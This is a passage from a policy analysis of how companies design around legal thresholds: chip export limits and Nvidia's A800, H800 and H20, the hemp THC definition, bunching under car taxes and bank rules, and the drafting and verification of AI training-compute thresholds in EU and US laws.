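One condition was a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score multiplies the operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a chip that many AI developers used at the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The other condition was about how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a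 second (GB/s), in both directions combined. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and a slow link leaves chips idle until they receive each other's results.

The A100's link ran at exactly 600 GB/s. The rule required a licence only if a chip met both the link-speed and processing conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 GB/s and its processing speed unchanged. In 2023 it also slowed the link on its newer H100 to make the H800, which scored more than three times the processing limit.

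Link speed matters in training, but customers could manage with less of it. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that overlapped communication with calculation so that the processors spent less time waiting. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. Because the bureau's rule covered only chips with fast links, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links and lose little, much as gun makers had lost little by removing bayonet mounts.

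The table compares five chips with the 2022 limits and the 2023 limits that replaced them, using Nvidia's published speeds and approximate chip areas. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Within the 2022 limits? | Within the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | No | No |
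| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | No | No |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the link-speed condition, after the bureau learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A high processing score, now called total processing performance, was enough on its own to make a chip subject to the rule. Export Compliance Daily reported that, according to officials, the score and the new density limit together would cover the A800 and H800 chips.

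The density limit dealt with a workaround that a score alone would have invited, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a chip has score P and area A, and a manufacturer divides it into n equal chips. Each has a score of only P/n, but its density is

(P/n) ÷ (A/n) = P/A,

the same as before. Dividing the chip therefore does not get it past a density limit. The manufacturer has to spread the same processing over more silicon, which costs money, or remove some of the processing.

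The new rule had two tiers, each with two routes into it.

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An exporter needed a licence to send an upper-tier data-centre chip to China. For a lower-tier chip, the exporter could notify the bureau, wait 25 days and ship if officials did not object. The rule did not cover chips scoring below 1,600, but a buyer would need about ten of them to match one H100 and would lose time moving data between them.

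The bureau also made some less dramatic changes. Companies had pointed out that there were several ways to calculate the 2022 score, and the bureau agreed that its notes had not been clear enough to produce consistent answers. Companies also objected to a catch-all provision covering any other item on the government's control list that met the same performance figures. They called it burdensome and possibly unworkable because each exporter had to search the list for itself. To make the numeric criterion usable, the bureau had to replace the provision with a short list of nine product categories, within which the numbers still applied.

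The bureau exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided that they scored below 4,800. It wanted to keep the rule from covering ordinary products as they improved. Export limits on computers had faced the same problem in earlier decades, and the government had raised them repeatedly. The rule still covered some powerful gaming chips, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. A few months later the company was selling Chinese gamers an RTX 4090 D that scored about 4,700.

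Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. Its score of 2,368 was just below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 minimum for the other route into that tier. Nvidia made the chip from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but disabled most of its processing power.

Nvidia plainly designed the H20, like the A800 before it, to stay within the legal limits. A law can still succeed when a maker does this, depending on how much performance the maker gives up. Nvidia cut the A800's link speed by a third but left its processing power unchanged. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, so a developer would need nearly seven H20s to do the same arithmetic as one H100. The 2023 rule aimed to limit the training of advanced models, and it did force Nvidia to give up much of the processing power used for training.

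The limit failed in a different way with the H20. The chip could read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and it kept the H100's fast link. When a language model writes an answer, its chips have to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than its score implied, though the score was a reasonable proxy for usefulness in training. Running models also came to matter more after 2023, as developers found that models solved harder problems if they could reason at length before answering. Lowering the limit to 2,300 would have caught the H20, but the next chip could have had slightly less processing power and the same memory speed.

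In April 2025 the Department of Commerce told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The letter worked quickly and addressed the property that the earlier score had left out, but it gave the company no warning. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published rule, and it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use.

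The government changed course that summer and agreed to license the H20. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for more powerful chips case by case. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 and have total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s, which added memory speed to the published limits. The H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory, fell within these limits. A few H200s reached China in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

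Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit, yet the US government had licensed it for sale. The limit still determines which exporters have to ask permission, but which chips China gets depends much more on the discretion of officials in both countries and of Nvidia.

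### The 0.3% limit on hemp

Hemp and marijuana come from the same plant species, cannabis. US law generally treated both as Schedule I drugs from 1970 until Congress legalised hemp in the 2018 farm bill. The bill defined hemp as the cannabis plant, and anything derived from it, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) by dry weight (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy*, 2026). Delta-9 is the main intoxicating compound in the THC family.

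Delta-8 THC can also intoxicate people, but the definition set no limit on it. Many sellers concluded that a product could contain any amount of delta-8 and still count as hemp if it stayed within the delta-9 limit. Gummies, drinks and sweets containing delta-8 and similar compounds went on sale across the country, some in packets that resembled those of well-known snacks. The DEA argued that products with certain synthetic compounds fell outside the definition, but several federal courts disagreed, according to *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns to reform marijuana laws.

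A stricter limit, even 0.1%, would not have closed this market, because a delta-8 gummy can contain almost no delta-9. Congress limited one chemical when its concern was intoxication. The definition of the fentanyl class had a similar gap, since it covered one chemical family and left out nitazenes.

The percentage caused trouble even for delta-9 itself. In a dried flower, 0.3% is very little. In food it may not be, because most of the weight is sugar or other ingredients. If the limit applies to a whole gummy weighing 4 grams, the gummy can contain

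4,000 mg × 0.003 = 12 mg

of delta-9 THC. States that license cannabis shops commonly treat 5 or 10 mg as a serving. The drafters had borrowed a concentration that distinguishes one crop from another and applied it to products whose effect depends on the dose.

Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025. The 0.3% limit for the plant now applies to total THC, including THCA, which turns into delta-9 THC when heated. A finished product may contain no more than 0.4 mg per container of all THCs and compounds with similar effects combined. The definition also excludes products with compounds that the plant cannot produce or that were manufactured outside the plant.

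A maker could try to get round the limit on finished products by wrapping each gummy separately, since the "container" is the innermost packaging. But a customer would have to unwrap 13 gummies to get 5 mg of THC, so a product just under the limit would be close to harmless. However, NORML warns that the limit would probably disrupt a new Medicare and Medicaid pilot programme that gives some patients access to hemp products containing up to 3 mg of THC.

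Someone must also decide which compounds have "similar effects" before a laboratory can add them up. Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to publish lists of these compounds, and of those the plant can produce naturally, within 90 days. The agency had still not done so in August 2026, nine months after the law passed. Without the lists, a laboratory that can measure milligrams precisely may still not know which chemicals to count.

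Only part of the new definition is in force. President Trump signed a delay on September 2, 2026 (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). On November 12, products with compounds that cannabis cannot produce, such as THC-O, lost their legal status as hemp. The 0.4 mg limit and most other changes are due to take effect on December 11. In early December, two senators, one from each party, were still revising a bill to replace the broader ban with regulation of the products (Angell, 2026, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*).

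The staggered dates have also created a temporary gap. The part of the definition now in force does not seem to exclude delta-8, because small amounts of it occur naturally in cannabis. The clauses that Congress postponed include the one on natural compounds made outside the plant, which would exclude manufactured delta-8.

### How economists measure bunching

Chip and hemp companies left a fairly clear record of what they were doing. In larger markets it can be hard to tell whether a product is just below a line by design or by chance. Economists look for bunching, an unusual cluster of products or firms on the favourable side of a legal line. They sort products into narrow bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the line, and use the curve to estimate how many products would have been near the line without the law. If n is the number observed in the bands on the favourable side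 and m is the number the curve predicts, the excess is

B = n − m.

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps, which *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) calls notches. In the paper's example, a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400, so an extra tenth of a mile per gallon lowers the tax by $900.

Sallee and Slemrod examined 1,221 ratings of taxed cars from 1991 to 2009, when every step in the tax schedule came at a rating ending in .5. They found 150 ratings ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 ending in .4, just on the higher-tax side. A smooth curve predicted about 125 of these 249 on the lower-tax side, so the excess, B, was about 25. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

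Sallee and Slemrod checked whether a quirk of engineering or testing could explain the pattern by looking at vehicles whose makers had nothing to gain. The pattern did not appear among cars efficient enough to escape the tax or among light trucks, which are exempt. Among taxed cars, the best sellers were the most likely to be on the favourable side of a line, which makes sense if a modification costs about the same to design however many cars a company sells. Canada introduced stepped taxes and rebates in March 2007, apparently to the surprise of manufacturers, and Sallee and Slemrod found evidence that companies then modified vehicles that were close to the new lines.

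The adjustments were often small. A manufacturer could reprogram the gears, use a slippery lubricant or add a panel that smoothed the flow of air under the car. Most of these changes save fuel, but not much. Over 100,000 miles, a car that gets 14.5 miles per gallon instead of 14.4 burns about 48 gallons less, and its buyer saves $900 in tax. Sallee and Slemrod calculated that, overall, the local adjustments cost more than the fuel savings were worth. A smoother schedule, in which the tax fell a little with every tenth of a mile per gallon gained, would have rewarded improvements at any mileage without favoring those near a threshold.

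These 25 or so extra ratings were about 2% of the taxed total, so the notches did not ruin the tax. The exemption for light trucks probably mattered more. Congress created it to protect farmers and tradespeople, but the category also included sport-utility vehicles, which became popular family cars. Chile had a similar problem when it taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Manufacturers introduced a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. A study of bunching around a fuel economy line would not detect that vehicle, because its maker changed its legal category rather than its fuel economy.

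Japan's fuel economy targets fell in steps as vehicles got heavier, so manufacturers could qualify for an easier target by adding weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that vehicles became heavier in response. An early draft by Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of Japanese vehicles were clustered at the weights where the target dropped. It estimated that the extra weight imposed costs on other people of $1,500 per affected car and $700 million a year across the market, which implies that the rule affected nearly half a million cars a year.

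Both countries wanted to save fuel, but American manufacturers had to improve fuel economy slightly to cross a threshold, whereas Japanese manufacturers could cross one by adding weight. A drafter who makes duties lighter for products with some secondary characteristic should therefore consider what would happen if companies added more of that characteristic. The law may only lose some of its coverage if the characteristic is harmless, but it can add to the damage if the characteristic is harmful.

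Bunching is useful evidence of redesign, but it does little to show whether a law measures the right property. Makers of delta-8 gummies had no reason to keep their products just under 0.3% delta-9, so a study that looked for a cluster there might have found none and wrongly concluded that the 2018 definition was working. The method also needs many products. Sallee and Slemrod had 249 ratings within a tenth of a mile per gallon of a line, whereas only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and many do not publish how much compute they use. A regulator that found two models just under a threshold could not fit a smooth curve to so few cases. It would learn more from the developers' design records, or from asking the developers what they had given up to stay below the threshold.

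### Banks and the $10 billion line

Banks can stay below a limit more simply, by not growing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones above $50 billion. Banks above $10 billion also faced a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit card payments, so crossing that line could reduce a bank's income as well as add compliance work.

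Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the resulting bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. Bankers have a reason to exaggerate the burden of regulation in surveys, but the profit a bank gives up by staying under $10 billion indicates how much it wants to avoid the rules. They compared banks' actual sizes with a model of how the banks would have grown otherwise, and found that the costs were substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates. Their method does not show whether the rules prevented enough harm to justify those costs.

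Keeping a bank's assets at $9.9 billion may be a success for the law if the aim is to limit the damage that one failure can do. It may also be a waste, if the bank would have made sound loans and posed little danger. Or the bank may be smaller only on paper. The debit card cap depends on a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank can sell some in December and buy others in January. This is harder to do when regulators decide which banks the federal consumer finance agency supervises, because they look at assets over four consecutive quarters.

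Size can also be the wrong measure. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply some of those rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. It was growing fast, not limiting its size to stay below the threshold. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and slow supervision, but also the lighter rules for banks of its size. A lower threshold would have applied stricter rules to Silicon Valley Bank, but also to banks of the same size whose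 depositors were much less likely to run.

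## Writing a compute threshold

A bank's assets appear on its balance sheet, but someone has to estimate the number of operations used to train an AI model. The drafter of a law that regulates models by training compute therefore has to choose a threshold and also decide which operations count, when to count them, who makes the estimate and who can check it.

Legislators accept this work because the alternatives are harder to apply. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, that governments can restrict access to the chips, and that people can count operations. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, similarly directs officials who review its definition to aim for one that developers can apply before training, that is simple, and that outsiders can verify (AGORA, *California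 SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Training compute meets the first two aims well but is much harder for outsiders to verify.

### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words or images that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single step. To make a prediction from one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 for each parameter and token.

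DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from 2024 that its developer trained on slowed-down export chips, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its compute was therefore about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the European Union's 10^25 threshold and a thirtieth of the American 10^26.

The formula counts only active parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting the full 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well over the European line.

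A more recent case is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot had trained an earlier model, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and made K2.5 by training K2's base version on roughly 15 trillion more. The two stages together come to

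6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

If Moonshot counted only the second stage, the result would fall by half. If it mistakenly used all one trillion parameters, the result would be 1.8 × 10^26, above every American threshold. Neither figure includes the later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour what worked.

The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran and by the useful operations each performed per second. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main run, or 54 days on its 2,048 chips. Spread over those chip-hours, 3.3 × 10^24 operations is about 3.4 × 10^14 per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's advertised peak for 16-bit numbers. That fraction is normal because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An inspector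 can check one method against the other. If a developer's token count implied that its chips had run faster than their peak, at least one of its figures would be wrong.

With 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would reach 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need almost four years at the same speed. The next table converts three legal thresholds into chip-hours at that speed and prices them at $2 an hour, the rental rate DeepSeek assumed when it estimated its own costs.

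| Threshold (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |

These costs are part of the case for a compute threshold. Students and small firms can't afford a $140 million training run, so a law that starts at 10^26 hardly needs to exempt them. A law that starts at 10^23 might, because a university department could afford $140,000. Prices will fall as chips improve, so cost will keep fewer small developers below any given threshold.

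### The wording of six measures

The main European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider has extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally qualifies if it exceeds that figure and can generate text, audio, images or video.

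American legislators have mostly copied one another. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law in many respects. Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records. Later that month, six members of Congress from both parties sponsored the federal FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

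| Measure | Threshold | Computation included | Training still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 "floating point operations" | Cumulative, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Provider must notify within two weeks of knowing the model will pass the line |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus certain types of output | Cumulative; a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses over a third of the original compute | As in the Act |
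| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" | Covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough compute |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed text, 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Covers whoever "initiates the training"; no mention of intention |
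| FRONTIER Act, federal bill, 2026 | Same as California | As in California, but with "other substantial modification" | Covers whoever "initiated the training"; no mention of intention |

The American phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is safer than the European one, which mentions only floating-point operations. Integers are whole numbers, floating-point numbers can have fractional parts, and chips can do much of a model's arithmetic with either. A developer that trained mainly with integers could argue that Article 51 did not count most of its computation. None of the six measures adjusts for the precision of the numbers, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. The export rules for chips do adjust for precision, by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits.

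Crossing the threshold also has different effects under European and American law. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the European presumption. Under the American definitions, a foundation model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its developer can show that it is harmless.

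The number in a compute threshold is easy to misprint. In the file of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that a sponsor's office released, the threshold is "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office has the intended figure, 10²⁶. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has "10º26", and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) have a nearly identical "10°26" in *The RAISE Act*, which they wrote for lawyers. When someone copies the Illinois bill into plain text, the superscript is lost and the threshold becomes 1026.

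A court is unlikely to conclude that a state meant to regulate every model trained with more than 260 operations. Still, anyone who quotes the FRONTIER Act should take the number from the official print of H.R. 9925. A new law can avoid the problem by writing the number out in digits. A U.S. Senate bill on data centres does this by writing a computing capacity as a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Naming the number in words is less reliable, because a septillion is 10^24 in American English and 10^42 in several European languages.

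The FRONTIER Act file has another proofreading error. Its definition of a developer refers to the compute figure in "subsection (l)", but that figure is in paragraph (12).

### Where 10^26 came from

The American figure dates from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. California's legislators used the same figure and phrase in SB 1047 the next year, and the wording then passed through SB 53 to New York, Illinois and the federal bill. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold back to the order.

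The order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. None of the later measures in the table kept that threshold. The order also required reports on clusters of chips with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days, so the requirement covered places where someone could train a model above the main threshold.

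President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had replaced the interim figure of 10^26. Three states have since written that figure into statute, but its repetition is weak evidence that danger begins near 10^26. Copying the figure does let a developer make one calculation for several laws, and SB 53 directs California's reviewers to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

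A drafter who wants to choose a compute threshold on its merits can estimate the compute of the weakest existing model that the law should cover and of the strongest one that it should not, then set the threshold between the two figures. If the second figure is higher than the first, no compute threshold will separate the two groups, and the law needs another criterion.

Existing thresholds show roughly what each order of magnitude covers. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission illustrated its 10^23 FLOP threshold with eight models of between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Models of that size can run on a laptop. A threshold this low is tolerable because crossing it mainly brings duties to document the model, and the heavier European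 duties start at 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 fall between the two European thresholds.

Only a handful of models exceed 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm also describes a recent federal order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency. That makes the figure easy to change, but developers cannot plan around it until the director sets it.

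### Which operations count

The three state laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this cumulative compute. Without such a rule, a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^25, call the result a finished model, and count the next 9 × 10^25 toward a different one. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* identified the rule as a difference between California's law and New York's original bill. New York adopted it in the 2026 amendment.

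The rule doesn't make clear whether some large items count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on its main run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. It also uses 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems and worked answers for the new one to learn from. With this synthetic data included, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the new model is covered. The American texts do not mention synthetic data, so the developer can argue that producing it was not part of the training run. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* is better on this point because it counts computation across all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation as an example.

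Reinforcement learning raises a smaller difficulty. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task, and the developer may discard most of them without updating any parameters. The American phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include the discarded attempts. The formula 6 × N × D does not fit them, since generating a token takes only about 2 operations per parameter. A developer that applied the formula only to the attempts it kept would report too little compute. As developers use a larger share of their compute for this stage, the chip-hours method becomes safer than the formula.

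A drafter can reasonably exclude the operations used in a failed run if the developer starts again from nothing. Those operations did not train the finished model, and counting them would mostly penalise developers for bad luck. The drafter can also exclude small experiments and safety tests, provided that the exclusion ends if the developer reuses the abandoned parameters. Counting every experiment a developer's staff ever ran would make the total much harder to calculate and less meaningful.

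A one-word change in the FRONTIER Act makes its counting rule less clear. The states count other "material modifications", while the federal bill counts any "other substantial modification". The bill separately defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition covers releasing parameters, which takes almost no computation, but might not cover a long stretch of extra training that doesn't change deployment. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably still count because the bill names them, but a developer that resumed ordinary training on new data, as Moonshot did with K2, could argue that this training doesn't count. The drafters could fix this by counting "any further training".

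The law must also say whose operations count. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it for a few hours. Under California's rule, the modified version is a frontier model because the count includes the original run. But the company is not a frontier developer, because that term covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. New York has the same safeguard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold. This wording probably leads to the same result but leaves more room for argument.

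The Commission's guidelines instead use a fraction of the original model's compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification took more than a third of that compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it may use a third of the relevant threshold.

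The allowance grows with the original model's compute, so it is generous for the largest models. A firm could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 10^26 and remain below one-third, although training a new model with that amount would put it at three times the systemic-risk threshold. SB 1047 used a fixed figure for the same purpose, which the California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1047* gives as 3 × 10^25 FLOP for an initial period. The two approaches nearly agree when the original model took 10^26 FLOP, and the fixed figure is stricter for larger models. When a developer shrinks a model by distillation or by storing its parameters less precisely, the Commission also counts the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

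### When to count

Every American definition in the table describes a frontier model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On its own, this wording would impose no duty on a developer until its training run passed that threshold, perhaps three weeks after it began. California and New York address the gap by covering a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute. The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act cover someone who starts training a frontier model but do not mention intent, so a developer that has used 6 × 10^25 operations could say that no frontier model exists yet and that it has not decided when to stop.

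Intention is easier to prove for AI developers than it was for drug sellers. A developer plans the size of a large training run months ahead, because it must reserve the chips and prepare the data, and it usually predicts the result from smaller models first. An investigator can ask for those written plans. The European rule similarly relies on what a provider knows, requiring it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

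How much this matters depends on when the duty applies. SB 1047 would have required safety measures before the initial training of a covered model, so its definition had to work with a forecast of compute. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 concentrates on the deployment stage. A developer that must publish a report when it releases a model can add up the compute it used. The early count is still useful under SB 53 because some duties can arise before release, such as reporting the theft of a model's parameters if the theft leads to injury.

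A model can also cross the threshold after release. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the cumulative rule makes the updated version a frontier model. Developers now update their models often, many times without a new name. A drafter can require developers to recalculate the total before each release and whenever further training adds, say, 5% to the last total.

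### Who estimates and who can check

The developer makes the estimate under all six measures, since nobody else has the figures. The American texts do not prescribe a method. On the related question of what the compute cost, SB 1047 and New York's original bill explicitly relied on the reasonable assessment of whoever trained the model. The Commission's guidelines accept either the formula or the chip-hours method, and allow an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. A drafter who permits a margin of error should also say whether a model is covered when the threshold falls within that margin. One solution is to cover a model whenever the upper end of the developer's range exceeds the threshold, which gives a developer with a precise measurement a reason to use it.

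If the European Commission designates a model by its own decision and has no count of the computation used in training, SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) allows it to infer the amount from the training's estimated cost, duration or energy use.

Ansari mainly criticizes the European and American thresholds for relying on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Most of the leading American developers publish neither parameter nor token counts, so outsiders can do little with the formula. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but its files do not record how many tokens the developer used.

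Informed people therefore disagree about which models exceed the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets California's threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs, whereas Crowell & Moring count a handful of models over it. Brookings is almost certainly wrong about the distance, since the largest runs of 2024 had already used as much as half the threshold of 10^26 operations. There is no official record that could settle the disagreement.

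The state laws do little to create such a record. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report for each new model. The report must include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not give training compute. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with their name, addresses, owners and contacts. The state office may ask for more, but the statute does not list compute. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, but only of large developers that the definition covers. A company that wrongly calculates its model's training compute as 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, files nothing and hires no auditor, so no official will see the calculations most likely to be wrong.

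Some outside checks are possible now. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn for billing. Ansari rates these records as ready to use, but they miss companies that own their chips and customers who split a run among several providers. One proposal would have cloud companies give a warning when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of a threshold. Software has also recognised AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

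Electricity use is a cruder check, but it is hard to evade completely. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. If 100,000 chips each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 29-day training run of 10^26 operations would use about 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, more than 900 times as much. A power company would notice that load but could not tell whether the customer was training one model or ten smaller ones, or running a weather simulation.

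Meters inside the chips would come closest to counting operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a law enacted now cannot depend on them.

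The law could require anyone who trains a model above half the compute threshold to keep records of chip-hours, token counts and training plans for several years, and to send the regulator a one-page calculation of the compute used. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this would apply to training runs costing about $70 million or more, whose developers already keep such records for their own accounts. The regulator would then know about models just below the threshold as well as those above it, and could check a doubtful total against the cloud company's bill.

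## Whether a compute threshold keeps covering the right models

Even if every developer counted its operations correctly, a fixed compute threshold would cover a different group of models each year. Developers keep spending more on training, so more of their models cross the threshold, which can make it over-inclusive. They also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The threshold can then be under-inclusive, because newer models below it match older ones above it.

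### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that keeps public records of AI models and the compute used to train them.

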